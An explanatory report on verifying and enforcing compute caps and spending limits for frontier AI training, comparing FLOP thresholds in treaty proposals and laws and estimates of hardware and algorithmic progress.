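# Can Limits on Compute and Spending for Frontier AI Training Be Verified and Enforced?

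## What a compute cap or a spending limit restricts

A compute cap forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, or operating a cluster of chips above a stated speed. A spending limit forbids a developer to spend more than a stated sum on training. Both are proposals for slowing frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and both restrict the resources used to build a model rather than what the finished model can do. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes so many operations that the totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

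A compute cap or spending limit faces three tests: whether outsiders can detect a breach, whether anyone can stop or punish it, and whether the limit still binds after some years of better chips and methods. The results depend a good deal on which quantity the rule limits.

### How developers make a frontier model

Development starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of data, mostly internet text, and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, or small pieces of words. In post-training, the developer improves the model, for example by fine-tuning it on narrower data, rewarding it for good answers or teaching it to use tools. Inference is running the finished model, whether for customers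 or for the developer's own research.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes post-training as far less compute-intensive than pre-training. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the costs of the two stages were becoming comparable by late 2025. Inference takes very little compute per answer, but with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed that of training by several orders of magnitude.

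Experiments compete with all these other uses for the same chips. Before a developer commits to a big run, its researchers try many smaller ones to find a training recipe that works. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that roughly half of the compute used in 2025 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went to inference and half to research and training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. This matters for a cap because published figures for "training compute" normally cover only the final run. For example, Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose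 from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, so limiting compute is the next best option. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's compute, data and size and its error in predicting text it has not seen. The error falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partial success, but in tasks such as arithmetic or driving safely, partial success is often not enough.

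*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists other practical advantages of using compute as a threshold. Compute is a number, so two parties can agree on what it means. A developer can estimate it before training from the number of chips and days planned, and an auditor can check it afterwards. Because very large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

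The chips are also scarce, and their production depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Even at that volume, chips are easier to track than better training algorithms because they are physical objects that someone has to buy and power.

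The proxy has become weaker since these laws were drafted. Caputo argued in early 2025 that rules based on the scale of pre-training would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their models, above all "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI has since partly supported his argument by publishing its models' perplexity after pre-training, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The comparison uses little test data, and changes in how models split text into tokens may distort it. Post-training and reasoning also use compute, so there is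 still a case for counting compute, though the case for counting only pre-training looks much weaker.

### From FLOP to chips

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a chip, much as a car has a distance travelled and a speed. The common yardstick is the H100, a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. Its peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026). Real training never reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another, so any conversion needs an assumed utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. The time a run takes is then

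time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, ban runs above 10^24, and allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s together perform about 7.9×10^15 FLOP/s, or 6.8×10^20 FLOP a day, so they need about 15 days for 10^22 FLOP and four years for 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Doing that in 100 days would take about 117,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

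| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | H100s for a 100-day run | What happens at this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 15 days | 3 | Monitoring begins under the draft treaty |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 230 | Prohibition begins under the draft treaty |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 years | 2,300 | EU duties begin |
| 10^26 FLOP | 400 years | 23,000 | California duties begin |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 2,000 years | 117,000 | Largest known run |

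These figures depend on the assumed precision and utilisation. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so in 8-bit arithmetic the 16 chips would need one week and two years respectively. Lower utilisation means that a run needs more chips or more time. Transformer cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's speed. At 50% utilisation, that hardware would have produced about 3.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10^25, which corresponds to 31% utilisation. At that rate, the largest known run would need nearly 190,000 H100s. A treaty that specifies both a number of chips and a number of FLOP therefore also has to specify the precision and utilisation used to convert between them.

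An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### The quantities a rule can limit

The most common kind of limit applies to the total FLOP of a single training run. Such a rule must define which operations count. Many published estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A cap per run also doesn't limit the number of runs, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow any number of runs the size of GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more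 than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month, and expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

A rule can instead limit the speed of a cluster. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold for data centres of 10^20 FLOP/s of theoretical capacity. That is about 100,000 H100s, which at 50% utilisation reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. A cluster of that size is hard to hide. But a developer with a slower cluster can train for longer, or link several sites at some loss of efficiency, so a speed limit alone doesn't cap the size of a run.

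Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations. Chips differ in computing power, so rules that limit them use H100-equivalents. That unit measures only arithmetic, but memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap in H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of that growth.

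Another option is to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to training or research. An inspector would then have to know what each chip is doing, which is much harder to check than the number of chips. The amount of compute such a limit allows for training also grows with the company's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If a rule had limited training to a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the company could have trained on about 17 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023.

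Then there are dollars. A simple identity connects them to compute:

compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar.

An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it runs at 50% utilisation for four years, roughly how long a leading chip stays in use for frontier training, it delivers about 2.4×10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity, buildings and staff. At that rate, $100 million of chip time buys 2.4×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If that continues for five years, $100 million will buy nearly 10^27 FLOP, and 2.4×10^26 FLOP will cost $25 million.

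A dollar limit and a FLOP limit that are equivalent at signing diverge as compute gets cheaper. The dollar limit permits larger training runs over time, while the FLOP limit keeps permitted runs the same size. But exceeding the FLOP limit also costs less each year, so more organisations can afford to do it. Neither limit holds capability constant, because better methods also get more out of each FLOP.

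### Caps and reporting thresholds

The AI laws of the European Union and California use compute as a reporting threshold, a figure above which legal duties begin. Neither law bans a training run because of its size. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model's risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also decide that a model poses systemic risk.

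California and New York both set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers above the threshold to publish information about each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest of these developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

These thresholds are measured in the same unit as a compute cap, but errors matter much more under a cap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and the evaluation clears the model. A cap has no such evaluation, so it prohibits harmless models above the line and allows dangerous ones below it.

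### The largest runs so far

According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6×10^26. Grok 4, at about 5×10^26, is still the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The quality of its estimates for specific models varies a lot. It has information about hardware and training time for Grok-3, but it labels its figure of 1.5×10^26 for Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 speculative. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

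No comparable public estimates exist for the closed models of 2026, whose developers don't disclose training details. The closest is a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on 4 December 2026. He said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that a threshold at 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish later clarified that his compute figure for the Claude models includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for larger runs behind Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

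This is a company's claim about itself, and no outsider has checked it. If it is right, the ranking of models by compute no longer matches the ranking by capability, at least near the top. It also shows how little of a developer's spending a cap per run would cover. At the 2025 price of an H100, the chip time for 10^26 FLOP costs about $42 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than 200 times as much.

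## The limits that have been proposed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter did not set a limit in FLOP or explain how to tell before a training run whether the resulting model would be more powerful than GPT-4. No major lab announced a pause in response.

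Scher and colleagues mention a later statement, from the end of 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until the public supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. An inspector could not apply that definition of superintelligence to an unfinished model either. Several groups have proposed limits that an inspector could at least try to check, with bans starting at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

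### Bans above a fixed amount of compute

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti had earlier co-written a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, that would ban AI systems above an agreed threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, *A Narrow Path* would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. They say it would also ban computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) and require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s).

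If that speed limit applies to the cluster that trains a model, it is much tighter than the limit on total FLOP. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In one year it would reach about 3×10^26, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

ControlAI's short brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, contains the two licence thresholds but no ban at 10^27. It would instead forbid certain capabilities at any amount of compute, including superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape the environment their developers put them in.

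Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also proposes 10^27 FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he asks countries to cap the total compute behind any AI output at that figure, and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. He describes both caps as starting values that governments could adjust.

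The essay's *Appendixes* count every computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model whose output served as training data. This closes a loophole, because developers often "distil" a large model by training a smaller one on its answers. Under this rule, the large model's FLOP count toward the smaller model's total. Trial models that researchers discard don't count, however. Since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, a good part of a leading developer's work would stay outside the cap.

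Aguirre would start with the United States alone. The president would ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses chips made there to stop runs above the cap, while American diplomats pressed other countries to do the same. The US could lift its pause if those countries refused. Under an eventual treaty, an international agency could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to proof of safety.

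*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of chip controls, registries and export rules that governments could use to halt training above a threshold. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of the ceilings found in regulatory proposals, and in its example, crossing that ceiling brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten record the threshold as a ban above 10^25 FLOP. Although Koopmanschap worked on both papers, the figure is better read as an illustration than as a firm demand for a ban.

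The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice and describes a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, even those far above the ceiling, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Without the post-training limit, developers could keep improving their old models by the methods that have produced much of the recent progress. The draft also invites exemptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

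The table compares these bans with AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which proposes limits on shares of compute. The last column estimates the chip cost of the largest run each ban would allow, based on the 2025 price of an H100 spread over four years of use.

| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would allow under supervision | Chip cost of the largest allowed run |
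|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4, for six months | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s | Training above 10^25 FLOP, with a licence | $420 million |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running a system above 10^20 FLOP/s | Training above 10^25 FLOP, with reporting | $420 million |
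| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a threshold, with 10^25 FLOP as an example | Not specified | $4.2 million |
| MIRI | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Training above 10^22 FLOP, with approval and monitoring | $420,000 |
| AI Futures Project | Using more than about 5% of a company's compute to advance capabilities | Safety research, if the company publishes it | Depends on the company's size |

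### Why the figures differ by a factor of 1,000

Aguirre explains the choice of 10^27 FLOP only briefly, saying that it was larger than any existing training run and that a higher or lower number might prove right once researchers know more about how capability grows with compute. It is still about twice the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, so a cap there would not have stopped any run on the public record. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, developers can advance the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute this cap allows.

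Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit is a blunt tool that leaves a lot uncovered. He doubts that it would prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the level of human experts across most fields, unless it were quite low. He wants the cap as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence, and relies on other laws for the dangers that come earlier. Companies whose systems are highly capable, autonomous and general at once would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Regulators would also license the riskier models. ControlAI similarly combines its thresholds with bans on particular capabilities. These other rules allow both proposals to set the compute cap above today's frontier.

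Scher and colleagues at MIRI don't trust licensing because, they argue, nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, including the regulators who would have to approve one. They think the only acceptable policy is to prevent anyone from building one until that is known. They therefore want a ceiling low enough to be safe even if the estimates behind it are wrong, and a ban on research into better algorithms.

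The proposals also differ greatly in how much improvement in methods they can withstand. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent rate is faster. After five years at threefold, a run of 10^27 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4×10^29 with today's methods, far beyond any existing model. A run of 10^24 would achieve what now takes 2.4×10^26, about half the compute used to train Grok 4. So even if the research ban failed completely, the lower ceiling would keep new models behind the current frontier for more than five years, provided that progress was no faster than threefold a year. The higher ceiling depends on an agency continuing to lower it.

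### MIRI's case for 10^24, and the objection to it

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can carry out AI research on its own. Scaling laws predict a model's error in predicting text, but a forecaster would still have to connect that error to some dangerous ability. They also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly. MIRI calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody would check which methods a developer used, so the treaty is also a gamble that even illegally improved methods would not be enough at that scale.

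Because of this uncertainty, MIRI argues for a low figure, comparing AI development to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also gives reasons to think the danger could be near. AI companies have begun to say that they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated research particularly worries MIRI because a research ban would be much harder to enforce once many people had such a system.

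MIRI estimates that a treaty would take one or two years to come into effect. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of between 3×10^24 and 9×10^24 FLOP using the methods available when MIRI made its proposal. That range includes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24, both of which MIRI describes as near the frontier. The ceiling might therefore still allow fairly capable new models on the day the treaty begins.

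One objection to a limit of 10^24 FLOP is that developers have already gone far beyond it without causing a catastrophe. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute and Grok 4 about 500 times. A ban that began at the current frontier would still stop developers from scaling up, but it would let companies replace an old model with a new one of the same size. It would also be easier to police because, as MIRI itself says, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips.

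MIRI accepts much of this. It does not think today's models are dangerous in the relevant sense, and it hopes the dangerous level lies above the best of them. But it doesn't know how far above, and a cap at the frontier would allow more capable models every year as methods improved. MIRI also points out that users would keep the models they already have, so they would lose less under the ban than one might expect from the figure of 10^24.

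This answers the question of margin well, but inspection remains difficult, and a lower ceiling can be broken with a smaller secret cluster. MIRI says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring, and admits inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, the largest its draft allows outside monitored facilities. It hopes a violator would be caught during the two years such a cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. A larger secret cluster would take less time, and MIRI acknowledges that this would remain a problem.

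### Limits on shares of compute

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask the government to slow AI development now, and the letter contains no compute cap or spending limit.

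About a week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested ways the US government could set the pace. The group had worked on them for less than a week and calls them tentative. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Any chips without customers would stand idle. The group sees this as a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data to use after the pause.

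A longer-lasting version would set two minimum shares. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that help with research. The company could still earn money from most of its chips. It would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Otherwise, a supposed customer could use part of the 70% to produce training material and send it back.

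The publication rule addresses the difficulty of defining safety research. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a company understands its own projects better than any regulator does. If the company has to publish everything it does with its safety share, secretly using that share to improve its models would also help all its competitors, who would pay nothing for the work. But researchers might avoid working with the company's most advanced methods for fear of giving them away, which could make their results less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5% and raising it later, and exempting some sensitive code from publication.

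These shares would be a drastic change for a company like OpenAI, which used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025. Yet they would not cap the size of a training run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 5% would be 85,000. If OpenAI did no other research, these could complete a run of about 3.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 50% utilisation, nearly three-quarters of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The limit would also loosen as the company's total compute grew. At OpenAI's recent pace of growth, its research compute would return to its original level less than two years after a cut from 50% to 5%. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and tighten the shares when progress is too fast.

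The group estimated the effect with its own forecasting model, assuming that the rule begins once AI can fully automate software engineering and that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In the projection, progress slows, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer to have that time later, when AI systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. The model relies on the group's own estimates of how AI research speeds up, and no government has tried such a rule, so the projection is better evidence of when a share limit would help most than of how many months it would add.

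Two further options address this weakness. One would bar companies from using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. In the group's projections, this allows faster progress than the compute shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The other would require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, below a maximum such as 1% a month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI have also proposed limits based on capability. The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option in theory, but compute shares have a practical advantage because an auditor can check a percentage, and a government cannot easily use a uniform percentage to punish a company it dislikes.

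All members of the group want strict limits by the time AI automates software engineering, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some think strict limits would clearly be good now, while others expect little or no benefit from starting so early. All of them support trials at a moderate level, such as a safety share of 5 to 20%.

The AI Futures Project had already published *AI 2040: Plan A*, an international plan in which countries agree on limits before the US has serious rules at home. Its measures are broadly similar, but with closer inspection because each country would have to trust what the others report. One measure is to retrofit chips so that they can only run existing models. The group warns that without such preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time to convince one another that nobody was training AI models.

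An international limit could last for years or even decades, and chips that nobody may use for frontier training would accumulate during that time. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use all of them for training at once and advance very quickly. To address this danger, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". A cap measured in FLOP has the same problem if it restricts training runs while companies continue to buy chips.

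### Limits in dollars

None of these proposals caps or freezes training budgets in dollars. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight detailed proposals for international agreements, and the four that set thresholds used FLOP, FLOP/s or a number of chips. The AI Futures Project's longer list of what a rule could target includes chip supply, AI researchers and public releases of models, but not spending. Much less detailed design work has therefore been done on spending limits than on compute caps.

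Some authors do use cost in a supporting role. Aguirre would have companies report the energy used and money spent on each AI output, and MIRI says one advantage of FLOP is that training compute tracks the resources a developer needs. MIRI estimates that a training run at its compute ceiling would cost around a million dollars. This is more than the $420,000 in the table, which covers only the purchase price of the chips.

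A freeze on budgets at today's level would be far more permissive than any of the FLOP bans. Anthropic's estimated compute spending for the third quarter of 2026 would pay for more than 20 runs of 10^27 FLOP if it all went to H100 time at 2025 prices. A freeze that covered only final training runs would be tighter, but auditors would have to separate those runs from everything else a company does with its chips.

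### Why opponents reject any cap

Critics have long argued that strict rules for frontier models concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the machine-learning site fast.ai, argued that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than those who can only use it through a restricted service. Rules that reserve full access for a few established companies would therefore give those companies an advantage even over the governments meant to regulate them. The essay addressed a proposed regulatory regime, not a compute cap, but its argument also applies to a cap that exempts existing models. Under MIRI's draft, a company that already owned a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep using it, but no newcomer could train one with as much compute. However, the cap would also stop established companies from extending their lead by training larger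 models.

Opponents also object to the loss of useful technology. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead in AI. They accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Much of the disagreement about caps is over how likely extinction is, because someone who thinks the chance is very small, or that companies can learn to control AI systems as they build them, has little reason to accept the same losses.

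A cap would also give governments new powers. Aguirre expects complaints about privacy and surveillance, and concedes that government control over how companies use large amounts of computation would look a lot like nationalising it. He would still prefer that to governments taking over the most powerful AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they believe the risk is lower than on the present course.

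In the United States, a common objection to limits is that China would overtake American companies if they slowed down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but expects China to need about a year to close it, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy during a pause. Scher and colleagues want a ban that extends to every country, while the AI Futures Project would let the US start alone, use the time to protect its models from theft, and speed up again if China was about to take the lead.

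## How much more a frozen budget or a fixed amount of compute buys each year

If one developer spent $100 million on training in 2024 and another spent the same in 2026, they would not end up with equally capable models. The later developer has better chips and better methods. Forecasters combine these two effects with spending in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency.

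Hardware price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency compares how much compute today's methods and those of a base year need to produce an equally capable model. If a run of 10^25 FLOP now produces as capable a model as 3×10^25 FLOP did a year ago, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and the run counts as 3×10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because better training data also contributes, so Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, uses the term "software progress" instead.

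A spending freeze still lets hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency improve, while a compute cap leaves only algorithmic efficiency to grow. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year and that methods become three times as efficient. After two years, a frozen budget buys 1.4² × 3², or about 18 times as much effective compute, and a fixed number of FLOP gives 3², or 9 times as much. If methods instead become six times as efficient each year, which is also a serious estimate, the figures are about 71 and 36. Over two years, freezing dollars rather than FLOP therefore roughly doubles the growth in effective compute, and using the higher estimate of algorithmic progress quadruples it.

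### Cheaper chips

The figure of 1.4 is roughly Moore's law, under which chips double in computing power about every two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 32-fold in a decade, or 1.41-fold a year. A spending limit depends on FLOP per dollar, though, and the best current figure, from Epoch AI, is a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 1.32-fold growth a year. At that rate, a frozen budget buys about 16 times as much effective compute after two years if methods improve threefold a year, and 63 times as much if they improve sixfold. The figures for fixed compute stay at 9 and 36.

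Older data give a similar rate. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that the compute used for the largest models was doubling every seven months and its cost every ten months. Together these imply that a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. Of the two factors that keep growing under a spending freeze, hardware is therefore estimated more reliably, and it is also the smaller. Developers gain from it only as they buy or rent new chips, since the chips they already own don't get faster.

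### How fast methods improve

Ho led two of the main attempts to measure algorithmic progress. The earlier one, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, starts from a scaling law:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The researchers scaled up N and D in the equation each year, treating later models as if they were larger and trained on more data than they really were. They fitted this equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year.

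The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of prediction error. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and put models and tests on a single scale, assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the difficulty of the test. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. They then related capability C to training compute F:

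C = k log F + b.

The number k describes how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b describes the quality of its methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, because those share the same data and methods. They then used k to calculate b for every model with known compute. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k averaged 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

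Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The three generations of Llama models give central estimates of 4x, 5x and 20x a year, with error margins that together run from 1x to 50x. The researchers distrust the highest figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

Their results also suggest that a cap on training compute would have slowed past progress on this scale by a little under half, provided that research continued at the same pace. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 with compute held fixed. Under a spending freeze, cheaper chips would have added another 0.05 units a year, so progress would have slowed by somewhat more than a third.

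Several other estimates fall between 3x and 4x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, cites a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) arrived at about 3.5x in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. These figures mostly describe pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He says his answer might change from day to day.

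### Reaching an old capability and going beyond it

Some of the highest estimates measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute for their level of capability. It finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model, counting post-training, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI lists a more cautious overall guess of 20x by the same author, Aaron Scher, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

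Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to do something an earlier model could already do. Frontier progress is how much more the best developers get out of a given amount of compute when they are trying to build a model better than any existing one. If every improvement saved the same fraction of compute at every scale, one number would describe both.

In practice, a developer that is catching up can copy methods that others have shown to work, train on a stronger model's answers, and prepare for tests on which earlier models have already done well. The first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to learn from. Ho and colleagues found a related gap. Their central estimate was 6x a year when they followed the most capable models and 9x a year when they followed the models with the best methods for their time.

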